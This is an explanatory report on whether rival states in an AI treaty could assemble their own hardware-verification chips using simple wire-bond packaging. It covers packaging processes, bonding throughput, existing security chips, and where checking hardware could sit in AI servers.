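# Can every treaty party assemble its own AI verification chips with simple wire-bond packaging?

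## What a verification chip is and what packaging does

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need a way for each state to check the others. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit what their AI data centres may do. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some sample rules. Developers would report their models during and after training, run only approved models (even inside their own companies), and prevent blacklisted uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Satellite pictures show the rough size of a data centre, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, but they can't show whether it is following the rules, because the same machines can run permitted and forbidden work. So each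 state would have to accept verification hardware inside its own data centres, next to servers that hold some of its most valuable secrets. An American operator would wonder whether Chinese-made hardware was copying its models, and Chinese officials would worry that American-made hardware was leaving things out of its records.

The chips inside those boxes are verification chips, which record, check or attest what AI hardware does so that another state can confirm compliance with an agreement. For now they are mostly proposals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, judged that many of the technologies involved still need to be built or stress-tested.

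Each state could respond to this distrust by making the chips it depends on, using an old manufacturing process and the simplest kind of packaging. Packaging turns a bare piece of silicon into a part that can be soldered to a circuit board. Cankaya proposes that a state should distrust any information-processing chip, even after inspecting it, unless that state both fabricated and assembled the chip at home. Under that rule, a state must be able to package a chip itself before it can fully trust it.

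### Prover, verifier and relying party

The prover is the state or company that owns the monitored AI hardware and must show that it complies. The verifier is the state or body that checks the prover's claims. Harack and colleagues note that under a treaty between rivals, a state can be both, acting as prover in its own data centres and as verifier in the other side's.

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and the verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Scher and Thiergart (2024) also have rival governments in mind. They suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how the United States and China would each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral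 agreement.

A company that buys a secure chip normally trusts at least one of the designer, the factory and the cloud provider. In a treaty between rivals, all three may be working with the user against the verifier. A large fraction of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed remarked on how different this was from the threats they usually study.

A given chip may have to satisfy only one side, the verifier or the prover. The relying party is the side that depends on the chip working as specified. For example, a verifier relies on a power sensor to report the true power draw, and a prover relies on the device that filters outgoing data to let no secrets through. The relying party is the one with a reason to build the chip itself.

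### The jobs such a chip might do

The job largely decides how capable the chip has to be, and the jobs on offer differ a great deal.

One modest job for a verification chip is to hold a secret key and sign records with it, as small security chips in ordinary computers already do. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of the key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. As long as the key stays secret, a signed log shows which device made it and whether anyone has altered it since. Someone who copies the key can forge the log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting the key with an enclosure that wipes it at any sign of tampering.

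A verification chip can also read sensors. Baker and colleagues list power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions as worth measuring. The verifier would use the readings to estimate how much computing took place, then check whether the prover's declared work accounts for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that governments could deploy power monitoring now, but only for coarse detection. A power reading alone does not distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation, and Ansari reports that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for such monitoring.

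A chip could also hash network traffic. A hash is a short string computed from a longer piece of data, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy passing data, on every information-carrying wire between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps would commit the prover to a record of everything that went in or out. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, and the prover could not substitute more innocent data. Stock exchanges already use taps built on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

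The most demanding job for a verification chip is to inspect the data entering and leaving an AI accelerator, the specialised processor that does most of an AI system's arithmetic. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) assign this job to a "guarantee processor", an auditable chip that monitors an accelerator and checks compliance with agreed rules. Depending on its position, it might have access to the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic or internal performance counters. Placing it closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic lets it observe more but makes it harder to add. Ansari lists the metering of operations on the accelerator itself among the methods that still need research and development.

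A verification chip may sign a log a few times a minute, or it may keep pace with an accelerator. These two kinds of chip have little in common beyond their purpose, and much of the disagreement about packaging comes from people picturing different kinds.

### From wafer to working part

Engineers first design a chip with specialised software. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the transistors and wiring for many copies of the design side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In the next step, called dicing, a saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate rectangles called dies.

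A bare die is of little use in a network tap because it is brittle and its electrical contacts are far too small and close together for an ordinary circuit board. The package spreads the contacts out to a spacing the board can accept, brings in power, carries away heat, and protects the silicon from moisture and knocks. After packaging, each chip goes to final test, where a machine powers it up, runs signals through it, and rejects it if it fails.

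The last steps matter somewhat more for a verification chip because each chip needs its own secret, and whoever loads that secret could keep a copy. Harack and colleagues mention one existing standard under which makers often load it after manufacturing. A state might therefore fabricate a die that no one has tampered with and still lose control of the secret in these last steps.

Different firms, often in different countries, do these steps. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for AI chips, in which one company designs the chip, another fabricates it, and outside contractors, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), assemble and test it. Some large manufacturers do their own packaging instead. CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging* cites an older industry estimate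 that at least 81 percent of the world's assembly, test and packaging is in Asia. A country with its own fab may still send chips abroad for packaging. James reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* (2026) that Nvidia's AI dies from Arizona were still going to Taiwan for packaging before plants in Texas built them into servers.

A chip's node, the generation of technology used to make it, is separate from its package. Manufacturers label nodes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes and denser circuits. A mature node is an older process, usually taken to mean 28 nanometres or larger. AI accelerators use the leading nodes because they need high performance. Harack and colleagues think verification devices outside the accelerator can mostly do without leading nodes, and suggest that rival states could even produce such devices together in older fabs. But a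 mature-node die can go into almost any package, so showing that an old process is good enough does not show that a simple package is.

### Four families of package

**Leadframe with wires.** A leadframe is a thin sheet of metal, usually copper, cut into a central pad surrounded by metal fingers. The packaging line glues the die face up on the pad, runs fine metal wires from the die's contacts to the fingers, and moulds plastic over the assembly. Because the fingers sit around the edge, the package has from a handful to a couple of hundred connections. Microcontrollers and sensor chips are commonly packaged this way.

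In a **small board with wires**, a miniature printed circuit board replaces the leadframe. The die still sits face up and the wires are the same, but copper tracks in the board connect them to solder balls spread across its underside, which makes room for several hundred connections. The wires mostly start from contacts around the edge of the die, so the die's perimeter still limits the number of wires.

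**Flip-chip** packaging replaces the wires with solder bumps. The manufacturer puts the bumps across the face of the die, turns the die over, and solders it to a layered substrate whose internal wiring spreads the connections out. Using the whole face instead of the rim allows thousands of connections. They are also much shorter than wires, which helps with fast signals and heavy currents. Desktop and server processors normally use this packaging.

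Advanced packaging here means placing dies side by side or stacking them, with connections far denser than an ordinary substrate can provide. Wire-bonded packages can also hold more than one die, but without such dense connections. Current AI accelerators depend on advanced packaging because they keep high-bandwidth memory, itself a stack of memory dies, right beside the processor die. According to *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023), the approach appeals to chip designers because it lets them combine components that different teams designed and manufactured separately, each on the process that suits it best. In principle, one of those components could be a verification die. Petrie and Aarne list a standalone die in the accelerator's package as one possible form for their guarantee processor.

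"Simple packaging" means wire bonding, whether the base is a leadframe or a small board.

### Three claims in one question

The idea that every treaty party could assemble its own verification chips with simple packaging contains three claims, and they can fail independently.

The proposal assumes that a wire-bonded package is technically adequate. Whether it is depends on the chip's signals, power and position, so the answer can differ from job to job. A chip that holds keys is an easy case because it exchanges little data with the outside world. If the verification chip has to sit in the same package as the accelerator, wire bonding won't work, however much spare wire-bonding capacity a country has.

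It also assumes that every party can do the work. An agreement between two large powers needs two capable states, but a treaty with dozens of members needs dozens, unless some members accept chips from someone else. A state may also be able to package chips without being able to make them, for example by running good wire-bonding lines with imported dies.

Assembling a chip at home does not guarantee that it can be trusted, because an imported die may already contain a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit that careful assembly does not remove. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats from design through manufacturing and concludes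 that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. Even if assembling a chip in China reassures Chinese officials, it gives an American operator no new reason to allow the chip near a server.

The published proposals for AI verification cover placement and supply chains in detail but packaging very little. Petrie and Aarne compare putting the checking logic on the AI chip, in its memory, in the network card or in a plug-in management module, and they discuss at length the tamper-resistant enclosure around it. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for guarantee processors secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. Baker and colleagues mention assembly and test companies mainly as another kind of supplier that security researchers tend to distrust. The detailed evidence on wires, solder bumps and substrates comes from the semiconductor industry and the engineers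 who study it, most of whom were thinking about phones, cars or weapons. Applying their findings to treaty hardware takes some inference, more for what a package can carry than for who can make one.

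## The case that simple packaging is enough

The optimistic case begins with chips that do simple tasks, such as signing a log or reading a power sensor. These chips handle little data, draw little power, and can work on a circuit board some distance from the accelerator. They don't need solder bumps or stacked dies, so they can go into the same kind of package as a microcontroller. Any state with a wire-bonding line could then assemble its own.

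The view is mostly right that simple packaging is enough for these jobs. It is weaker on the chip's position, because a chip on the board receives only the readings that other components pass to it, and the prover owns those components.

### Assembling a wire-bonded chip

Wire bonding is old. National Semiconductor's *Semiconductor Packaging Assembly Technology* (August 1999) described the basic leadframe process as relatively unchanged over the previous 30 years, and the steps are much the same now. *Golden Line Driven Design and Process Solutions for Mold Flash Elimination* (2026), a Philippine industry paper, lists them as mounting the die, bonding the wires, moulding, and sawing the finished packages apart. The paper covers the quad flat no-lead package, or QFN, a small flat leadframe package with contacts along its bottom edges instead of legs. Many security chips come in a QFN or a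 close variant.

First, a machine grinds down the back of the wafer until it is between about 0.05 and 0.6 millimetres thick, according to Semiconductor Digest's *From dicing to packing*, an older walk-through by Patrick McKinney of the packaging contractor Amkor. The wafer then goes onto sticky tape, stretched across a steel ring, that will hold the dies in place once they are cut apart. A saw with a diamond-studded blade cuts along the narrow lanes between the dies while purified water washes away the silicon dust.

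A die-attach machine pushes each die up from the tape with needles, lifts it by vacuum, and sets it on a dab of glue on the leadframe. The glue is usually epoxy filled with silver particles, which help carry heat out of the die. National Semiconductor's version cured at 125 to 175°C and formed a layer 25 to 50 micrometres thick. Air pockets in the glue weaken the joint and trap heat, and an uneven layer can spoil the wire bonding that follows. One leadframe strip, roughly 5 by 20 centimetres, can hold several hundred dies, and an oven cures many strips at once.

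Next, the bonding machine feeds gold or copper wire through a fine ceramic tube. National Semiconductor used wire 23 to 33 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hair. An electric spark melts the end of the wire into a ball, and the machine presses the ball onto one of the die's aluminium contacts for a few milliseconds, with heat and ultrasonic vibration. Gold and aluminium are joined by a thin alloy layer that forms between them. The machine then draws the wire into a loop, welds the other end to a finger of the leadframe, and moves on to the next wire. Cameras find the contacts on each die, so the operator doesn't have to aim.

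Much of the skill lies in getting that joint right. Too much force cracks the glass layers under the contact. Too much heat, such as five hours at 350°C, makes the alloy brittle, and the ball eventually lifts off. Copper wire needs an inert gas around it to keep it from oxidising. National Semiconductor checked samples by hooking a wire loop and pulling until something broke, and 25-micrometre wire had to withstand at least 4 grams of force. Operators also sheared balls off sideways and baked some samples at 175°C for up to a day to see how the joints would age.

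To mould the packages, a press melts pellets of epoxy and forces the liquid into cavities around the dies. The epoxy contains fused silica so that it expands with heat at about the right rate. If the flow is badly controlled, it sweeps neighbouring wires together and shorts them. After the epoxy cures further in an oven, the line cleans off stray resin and plates the exposed metal so that it will take solder. National Semiconductor mostly plated with tin and lead, and also offered nickel and palladium; lead-free finishes have since become the norm. A laser marks each part. A saw then cuts a strip of QFNs into single packages. For older package styles, a press instead cuts the legs free and bends them into shape. The finished parts go to electrical test.

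McKinney counted as many as 150 steps, taking two to five days. He gave a yield target above 99 percent and wrote that the best factories lost fewer than 50 parts per million to manufacturing defects. The American manufacturer NEOTech claims yields above 99.99 percent in a press release, I-Connect007's *NEOTech Significantly Improves Wire Bond Pull Test Process*. These companies are describing their own established lines. A new line would probably do worse, and even an experienced one can lose parts to mundane problems such as resin leaking during moulding. The Philippine paper reports more than halving that defect, which raised yield by less than 5 percent.

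A low yield at the start wouldn't matter much, because the dies are small and cheap. A state that threw away one chip in ten would still have plenty. Chips that pass the test and fail later are more worrying, since a dead verification chip in a data centre looks a lot like a sabotaged one. Carmakers have a similar concern, and Semiconductor Engineering's *The Race To Zero Defects In Auto ICs* reports that they are demanding no more than 10 defective parts per billion. That article covers wire-bonded chips, so wire bonding doesn't prevent a factory from aiming for that limit, though an inexperienced one wouldn't reach it quickly.

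The bonding machine doesn't need an unusual building either. Westlake University's laboratory page, *Wire Bonder*, describes an automatic model about a metre wide and 1.8 metres deep. It weighs 800 kilograms, draws 1,500 watts from an ordinary supply, and needs compressed air. Finding a supplier for the machine, wire and resin is a separate problem for a state.

### Security chips already on sale

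The best-known chip similar to a verification chip is the trusted platform module (TPM), found in most modern PCs. It holds secret keys and signs records of which software a machine started. Petrie and Aarne list TPM processors among existing designs that could meet at least a minimal version of what they want from a guarantee processor.

TPMs come in very small packages. *SLB 9672 TPM 2.0* (2024), a datasheet from the German chipmaker Infineon for a current model, lists a 32-contact UQFN, which is an extra-thin QFN. The version for cars, described in Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLI 9670 TPM2.0* (2024), also has 32 contacts. It connects to the rest of the machine over a serial link running at up to 43 megahertz, which is slow by data-centre standards but fast enough for signing logs. STMicroelectronics' *STSAFE-V100-TPM* lists two options, a 32-contact package of the same family and an older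 style with 20 pins.

STMicroelectronics also notes that both packages follow a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM. Treaty parties could likewise agree on one small package and contact layout, so that designers could leave a place for a verification chip on a server board without knowing which state would supply the chip. A package that only a few firms could assemble would be a poor choice for this standard.

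TROPIC01, from the Czech company Tropic Square, is closer to what a treaty would need, because outsiders can audit its design. It is a secure element, a chip that stores keys and does cryptography for a larger processor. The company's draft *TROPIC01 datasheet* shows a 32-contact QFN package measuring 4 by 4 millimetres. Its *TROPIC01 developer zone* web page gives the same package and lists the chip as ready for volume production.

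TROPIC01 already does several things that a log-signing chip would have to do. It generates random numbers, makes and checks digital signatures, and keeps counters that run down from a set value and survive a power cut. A record-keeper can use such counters to show that nobody has removed an entry from the middle of a log. Two copies of the processor run in step so the chip can detect a fault or attack that disturbs one of them. All this takes very little hardware. The processor has 24 kilobytes of working memory for instructions and 16 for data. The chip runs only firmware that Tropic Square has signed, and the company installs each chip's key and certificate during manufacture. A state making its own version would have to sign the firmware and install the keys and certificates itself.

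OpenTitan is a larger open design for a root of trust, the chip that the rest of a computer's security depends on. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first such chips, made by the Taiwanese firm Nuvoton, were in Chromebooks on public sale, after seven years of work by Google and its partners. *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks*, from lowRISC, the non-profit that hosts the project, added that Google was also bringing OpenTitan into its data centres and expected it there later that year. A state that wanted a design it could read line by line could therefore start from OpenTitan, whereas developing its own from scratch could take years.

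A package's outline doesn't prove that there are wires inside it. Semiconductor Digest's *The back-end process* describes a production line that flips dies over and solders them straight to a leadframe, and the result can look the same from outside. Wires are still likelier for a chip with 32 contacts and a slow serial link, since they are cheaper and the chip doesn't need solder bumps. The argument only requires that wires could do the job, and the geometry suggests they could. Even at the 90-micrometre spacing that National Semiconductor used in volume in 1999, ten contacts take up less than a millimetre along one side of a die, so forty would fit around a die one millimetre square.

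The manufacturing node is harder to establish. Datasheets have to include the package's shape because board designers need it, but they don't have to include the manufacturing process. Infineon mentions that its car TPM uses flash memory, and conventional flash is difficult to build into a chip on processes much below 28 nanometres, so that chip probably uses a mature node. The commercial record supports the claim about packages better than the claim about old fabs.

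### Where the chip could sit in a server

Simple packaging helps only if the chip can collect useful information from outside the accelerator's package. Petrie and Aarne describe several places where a guarantee processor could be installed without changing the accelerator.

A verification device could plug into a PCIe slot, the standard connector for adding drives and cards to a server. Each tray of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, has eight PCIe slots for drives, and operators may not use all of them. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory directly over this connection. A device in a spare slot might be able to take occasional snapshots of what the accelerator is working on, but it couldn't follow everything. Petrie and Aarne put the memory traffic of an H100, Nvidia's accelerator from 2022, at about 3 terabytes a second, and the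 PCIe connection at 128 gigabytes a second, or about 4 percent as much. A small wire-bonded chip would handle much less than that, so it would have to take small samples or sign results that a faster chip had read.

The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) may be an easier place to put a verification chip. This standard plug-in card handles a server's management and security, such as switching the server on, monitoring its temperature and checking its firmware. The card can already read information about the board, such as power use. Operators can replace it without replacing the motherboard, and the accelerator's speed doesn't depend on it, so swapping in a treaty version would cause relatively little disruption. NVL72 uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections.

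The least intrusive option is to measure power from outside. An early flexHEG prototype does this with high-resolution power readings. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. The proof of concept was not intended to meet the paper's full security requirements, but it suggests that the electronics around the accelerator can be cheap and ordinary.

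In all these positions, an add-on chip could be in use much sooner than checks built into accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerator designers would need one to four years to build checking hardware into their products. Older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total before most frontier computing ran on machines with built-in checks. An add-on could go into existing servers, including ones whose maker refuses to cooperate. This may be the best argument for simple chips if governments reach an agreement in a hurry.

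However, readings taken away from the accelerator's main data path are easier to falsify. Petrie and Aarne make this point about the DC-SCM, and it applies to power sensing as well. If the management card gets its power figures from a sensor on the server board, the prover could replace the sensor with one that always reports an idle machine, or bypass it with a second cable. The verification chip would then produce a valid signature for the false reading, even though it was working as designed.

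Direct memory reads have the same difficulty. The request and the answer pass through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might substitute false data. In April 2025, when they wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects customers' data from whoever runs the server, also blocked outside devices from making such reads. Nvidia might have to change this for a treaty to use direct memory reads.

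There are partial remedies. Power use is hard to fake with software alone, so a cheating prover has to alter hardware, and inspectors can find the alterations. If the verifier also collects network records, memory snapshots and temperatures, the prover has to falsify all of them consistently. A sealed enclosure around a whole server tray would protect the sensor and its wiring, and it wouldn't have to fit closely around the accelerator as a chip-sized enclosure would. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and they think tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed would probably be difficult.

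They also expect that a state could put hundreds of specialists on the problem. The remedies therefore look strongest against large-scale cheating, where the prover must alter thousands of trays and an inspector needs to open only a few. They are weaker where altering a handful of machines would be enough to break the rule. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the checking chip directly on the data path, which places far greater demands on the chip and its package.

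Small chips also can't check much arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to be able to redo the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. That is only about half a percent of a Blackwell, but it is still far more computing than a chip like TROPIC01 can do. The case for simple packaging is therefore limited to signing, sensing and record-keeping.

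### How many chips one machine could bond

The case for simple packaging is strongest on production volume. A 32-contact chip needs at least 32 wires if every contact is in use, and this estimate assumes 40 to allow for extra power and ground wires. If a bonding machine makes 15 wires a second and runs 80 percent of the time, it runs for about 25.2 million seconds a year and makes about 378 million wires, enough for about 9.5 million chips.

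The figure of 15 wires a second is realistic. C2MI, a microelectronics centre in Quebec, gives 65 milliseconds per wire, or about 15 wires a second, for its automatic bonder on a typical product with very closely spaced contacts, which is a harder job than this one. Thomasnet's *IC Ball Bonder offers 35 µm fine pitch capability* (2004), a press release, gives 63 milliseconds for a then-new machine from Kulicke & Soffa, a leading maker of bonders. University of Waterloo's *Automatic Wire Bonders* lists a model that reaches up to 17 wires a second, and McKinney's older article gives 11 wires a second.

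| Source of the rate | Wires per second | Chips per year (40 wires each, 80% uptime) |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Digest | 11 | 6.9 million |
| C2MI | 15.4 | 9.7 million |
| Thomasnet | 15.9 | 10.0 million |
| University of Waterloo (peak) | 17 | 10.7 million |

These rates may not include the pauses between chips, when the machine moves the strip along and its camera finds the next die. At C2MI's rate, the 40 wires take 2.6 seconds. If the pauses add one second per chip, which is a guess, the yearly total falls from 9.7 million to 7.0 million. Newer machines would make up some of that loss. I-Connect007 reported in 2025 that the latest bonder from ASMPT, another large equipment maker, produces 38 percent more per unit of floor area than the model before it.

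Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. At C2MI's rate and 80 percent uptime, one machine could bond a verification chip for each of them in about 14 hours, or for each of a million accelerators in five to six weeks.

The world produces millions of AI accelerators a year. Analysts often count them in H100 equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips, so an accelerator with 2.5 times the power of an H100 counts as 2.5. If a year's output were 20 million equivalents, all in accelerators of that kind, there would be 8 million physical accelerators to monitor, and one bonding machine working at C2MI's rate could bond the verification chips for all of them. If the 20 million were physical accelerators, the job would take three machines, with the third mostly idle.

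The number of verification chips needed also depends on the design. An NVL72 tray holds four accelerators, so using one chip per tray instead of one per accelerator would cut the number by three quarters. But Petrie and Aarne suggest using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote, so that one bad chip can't determine the result on its own. Three chips for each of 20 million accelerators would be 60 million chips, which would require seven wire bonders. Commercial packaging plants run far more than that. Under any of these assumptions, wire bonding would not limit how many verification chips the world could make.

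The supply of dies looks manageable too. A die 2 millimetres on a side would fit comfortably in a package like TROPIC01's, and a 200-millimetre wafer holds roughly 7,000 of them. One bonding machine would use about 1,400 wafers a year, which is a small order for a commercial fab.

However, bonding is only one step on the line, and the slowest step limits output. Testing could easily be slower. If each chip spends ten seconds in a tester while the machine checks its circuits and loads its secret key, one test position handles 2.5 million chips a year, and the line needs four of them to keep up with one bonder. The saws, die-attach machines, presses and ovens have to keep up too. A careful state would also want at least a second bonder and a stock of spare parts, because with only one bonder, a single broken part would stop its whole supply.

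Qualification takes longer than any of this. Before releasing a new material or assembly method for production, National Semiconductor did a feasibility study, built prototypes, ran trial assembly and tests, studied the process settings in full, and made production lots that had to pass reliability tests. Stress tests of packaged chips commonly run for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and a failure can mean starting again. For the strictest customers, checks continue after qualification. NEOTech, which follows American military standards, cut its pull tests from two and a half hours per assembly to about one. Bonding a 32-contact chip takes 2.6 seconds, though NEOTech's assemblies are presumably more complicated.

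The calculation also assumes skilled engineers. If someone sets the force or temperature wrong, a bonder can make 15 bad wires a second, and the fault may not show until the chips have been hot for months. Engineers learn to catch such faults by running a production line and studying what breaks. A state that already packages microcontrollers or car chips has those engineers, but a state starting from nothing could buy the machine long before it had anyone able to run it well.

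## The case that the checking hardware must share the accelerator's package

One remedy for falsified sensor readings is to put the checking hardware where the accelerator can't work without it. Petrie and Aarne make the fullest case for this. Most of their reasons get stronger the closer the hardware is to the accelerator's die, though they don't claim it has to be inside the accelerator's package, and one of the designs they find promising sits outside it. Putting the hardware inside the package rules out both wire bonding and assembling the chip domestically.

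### The interlock

Petrie and colleagues described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in an interim report in August 2024. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later commissioned a three-part series on the idea. A flexHEG device pairs the guarantee processor with a secure enclosure, which either reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the accelerator. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can change the rules later if enough of them approve. A developer could use the device to prove, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations. The guarantee processor would check this locally and sign a certificate, so no inspector would need to see the model.

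In the interlock design, every instruction and every piece of data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, or at least through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. If the interlock is the only path into the accelerator, disconnecting it cuts off the accelerator's instructions and data, so the prover can't keep computing as they could after bypassing a power sensor. The interlock also treats the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's designer has to share fewer secrets and engineers can adapt the interlock to a new model more quickly.

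An interlock can also encrypt outgoing data, which gives it some control over which accelerators work together. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor then looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, or sends the list to an outside body that approves it and supplies the keys. The processor makes a new key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key, and sends it only to the approved devices. An undeclared accelerator on the same link would receive data it couldn't decrypt. This matters because a single accelerator in a large training run seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and the purpose of the work shows mainly in how data moves between accelerators. However, an attacker who breaks into one device gets the keys of every device that sends data to it.

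Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic would take the equivalent of about 0.5 percent of the accelerator's computing power for the wider network, about 3 percent for direct links to other accelerators, and about 11 percent for memory. A simpler interlock could read the buffer and leave encryption to other hardware. Ansari points out that the published literature doesn't cover how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor. Ansari considers one processor in one enclosure easier to protect than logic scattered across a chip, but it is also a single point of failure.

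The verifier must trust an interlock to miss nothing, and the prover must trust it to pass data through unchanged. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could design one to stop the other side's accelerators on a signal. It could also introduce small, unpredictable errors that hold up research, much as the Stuxnet malware secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. A chip that only reads a power sensor can do neither. Moving the chip onto the data path improves the evidence but makes it much more important who built the chip.

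### Four places to put an interlock

The interlock could be a block of circuits on the accelerator's own die. To alter signals there, an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits, and would have to repeat the work on every accelerator. A fab would also print the accelerator and the block from the same masks (the stencils that define a chip's circuits), so nobody could divert accelerators before the guarantee processor was installed.

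Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes the on-die approach further by proposing thousands of small security blocks throughout the accelerator. Each block would separately check that the owner had current permission to use the chip. Ansari puts a block at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. The blocks would switch an accelerator off rather than record what it does, but the design shows how difficult on-die hardware could be to remove, since an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks.

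The interlock could also be a chiplet, a small die made to share a package with others. Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, modelled the cost of security chiplets in general. They assumed a 65-nanometre security chiplet beside 7-nanometre processors, so a mature node may be good enough even for a chip inside the accelerator's package. In their model, a reusable chiplet became cheaper than building security into each processor once a company sold more than six versions of its product. That would suit a treaty, which has to cover accelerators from several companies. Their simulations also suggested that very frequent checks should stay on the processor's own die if the processor has to wait for them. This might be a problem for a chiplet that must approve each transfer, but it wouldn't affect one that only records what passes.

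The checking hardware could also be built into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM holds the model's weights and many of the intermediate results, so a processor there could take snapshots or repeat a random share of the calculations. Every leading accelerator uses HBM, and it is hard to manufacture, so a prover couldn't easily swap in a version without the checking processor. Petrie and Aarne note that Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the main suppliers, are already trying to add processing to HBM for commercial reasons.

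Outside the package, the interlock could be a separate component that works as a network relay or switch. Petrie and Aarne are most interested in replacing the network interface controller (NIC), which connects accelerators to the wider data-centre network. Amazon already fits its own NICs to NVL72 racks, so a third party could probably make a treaty version without much help from Nvidia. But the 72 accelerators in such a rack exchange data through switches inside the rack, bypassing the NIC. If a prover ran a modest job entirely within one rack, little more than the input data and the result would pass through the NIC. An interlock in the rack's switches would have access to more of the traffic, but Nvidia makes those switches.

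This gap is the best technical reason to put the checking chip inside the accelerator's package, where it can observe the computation directly instead of inferring it from network traffic.

### A chiplet beneath the memory

Petrie develops the memory option in *Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 workshop paper that proposes placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks. There the chiplet could observe what the accelerator reads from memory and writes back. It could attest to a snapshot of the memory, the instructions the accelerator received, or the correctness of the accelerator's calculations.

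To check a calculation, the chiplet monitors the inputs going out and the result coming back, recomputes a small, randomly chosen part of the result, and compares its answer with the one returned. If the prover had faked 1 percent of the work, 500 random checks would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. The chiplet can therefore be far slower than the accelerator and still catch substantial cheating, as long as the prover can't predict which parts it will check.

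Petrie argues that the chiplet would work with several companies' accelerators, because they all follow the same HBM standard, and that its position in the package would make it hard to tamper with. A verifier also wouldn't have to trust any other component, including the accelerator die, to rely on the evidence. The verifier may value this most, since the prover's own industry may have made that die.

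A chiplet under one HBM stack would still monitor only part of the memory, because a Blackwell accelerator has eight stacks. It would have to combine its records with those from chiplets under the other stacks. Even together, the chiplets would miss data that stays in the accelerator's own caches, because that data never reaches HBM.

The memory industry's move toward custom base dies, the bottom layer of the stack, would help. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe these dies arriving with the HBM4 generation and mention Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI among the companies planning custom memory. In *Marvell's Custom HBM Upends Memory Orthodoxy*, XPU.pub expects customers to change only the base die, not the memory dies above it. Marvell, a chip designer, is working on this with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. A treaty body could ask for a checking function in the base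 die, but it too would have to go through a memory maker.

### How an accelerator package goes together

Assembly starts at the memory maker, which tests each memory stack and sells it as a finished part. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a stack of memory dies on a base die, with very closely spaced solder bumps, called microbumps, that connect it to its neighbours. Vertical metal connections, called through-silicon vias, run up through the stack. HBM4 allows 16 memory dies in a stack and a 2,048-bit connection to the accelerator, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM*.

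A fab also makes the interposer, a thin slab of silicon that contains wiring but no transistors. Aghanoury and colleagues note that a mature process is good enough for this and produces almost no defects. Some packages use small silicon bridges under the gaps between dies instead of a full interposer.

A placement machine then sets the accelerator dies and memory stacks face down, side by side on the interposer, aligning the microbumps to within a few micrometres. Heat melts the solder and forms thousands of joints. Liquid resin fills the narrow gap under the dies and hardens. The packaging line moulds plastic around the dies and grinds the top flat. It then thins the interposer from below until its vertical connections show, and adds larger solder bumps on that side.

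The finished module goes onto a layered substrate, much as a single flip-chip die would. Because a Blackwell accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, the assembly line adds a heat-conducting layer and often a metal lid. At final test, machines run the accelerator under heavy load, disable faulty blocks, and reject modules that fail.

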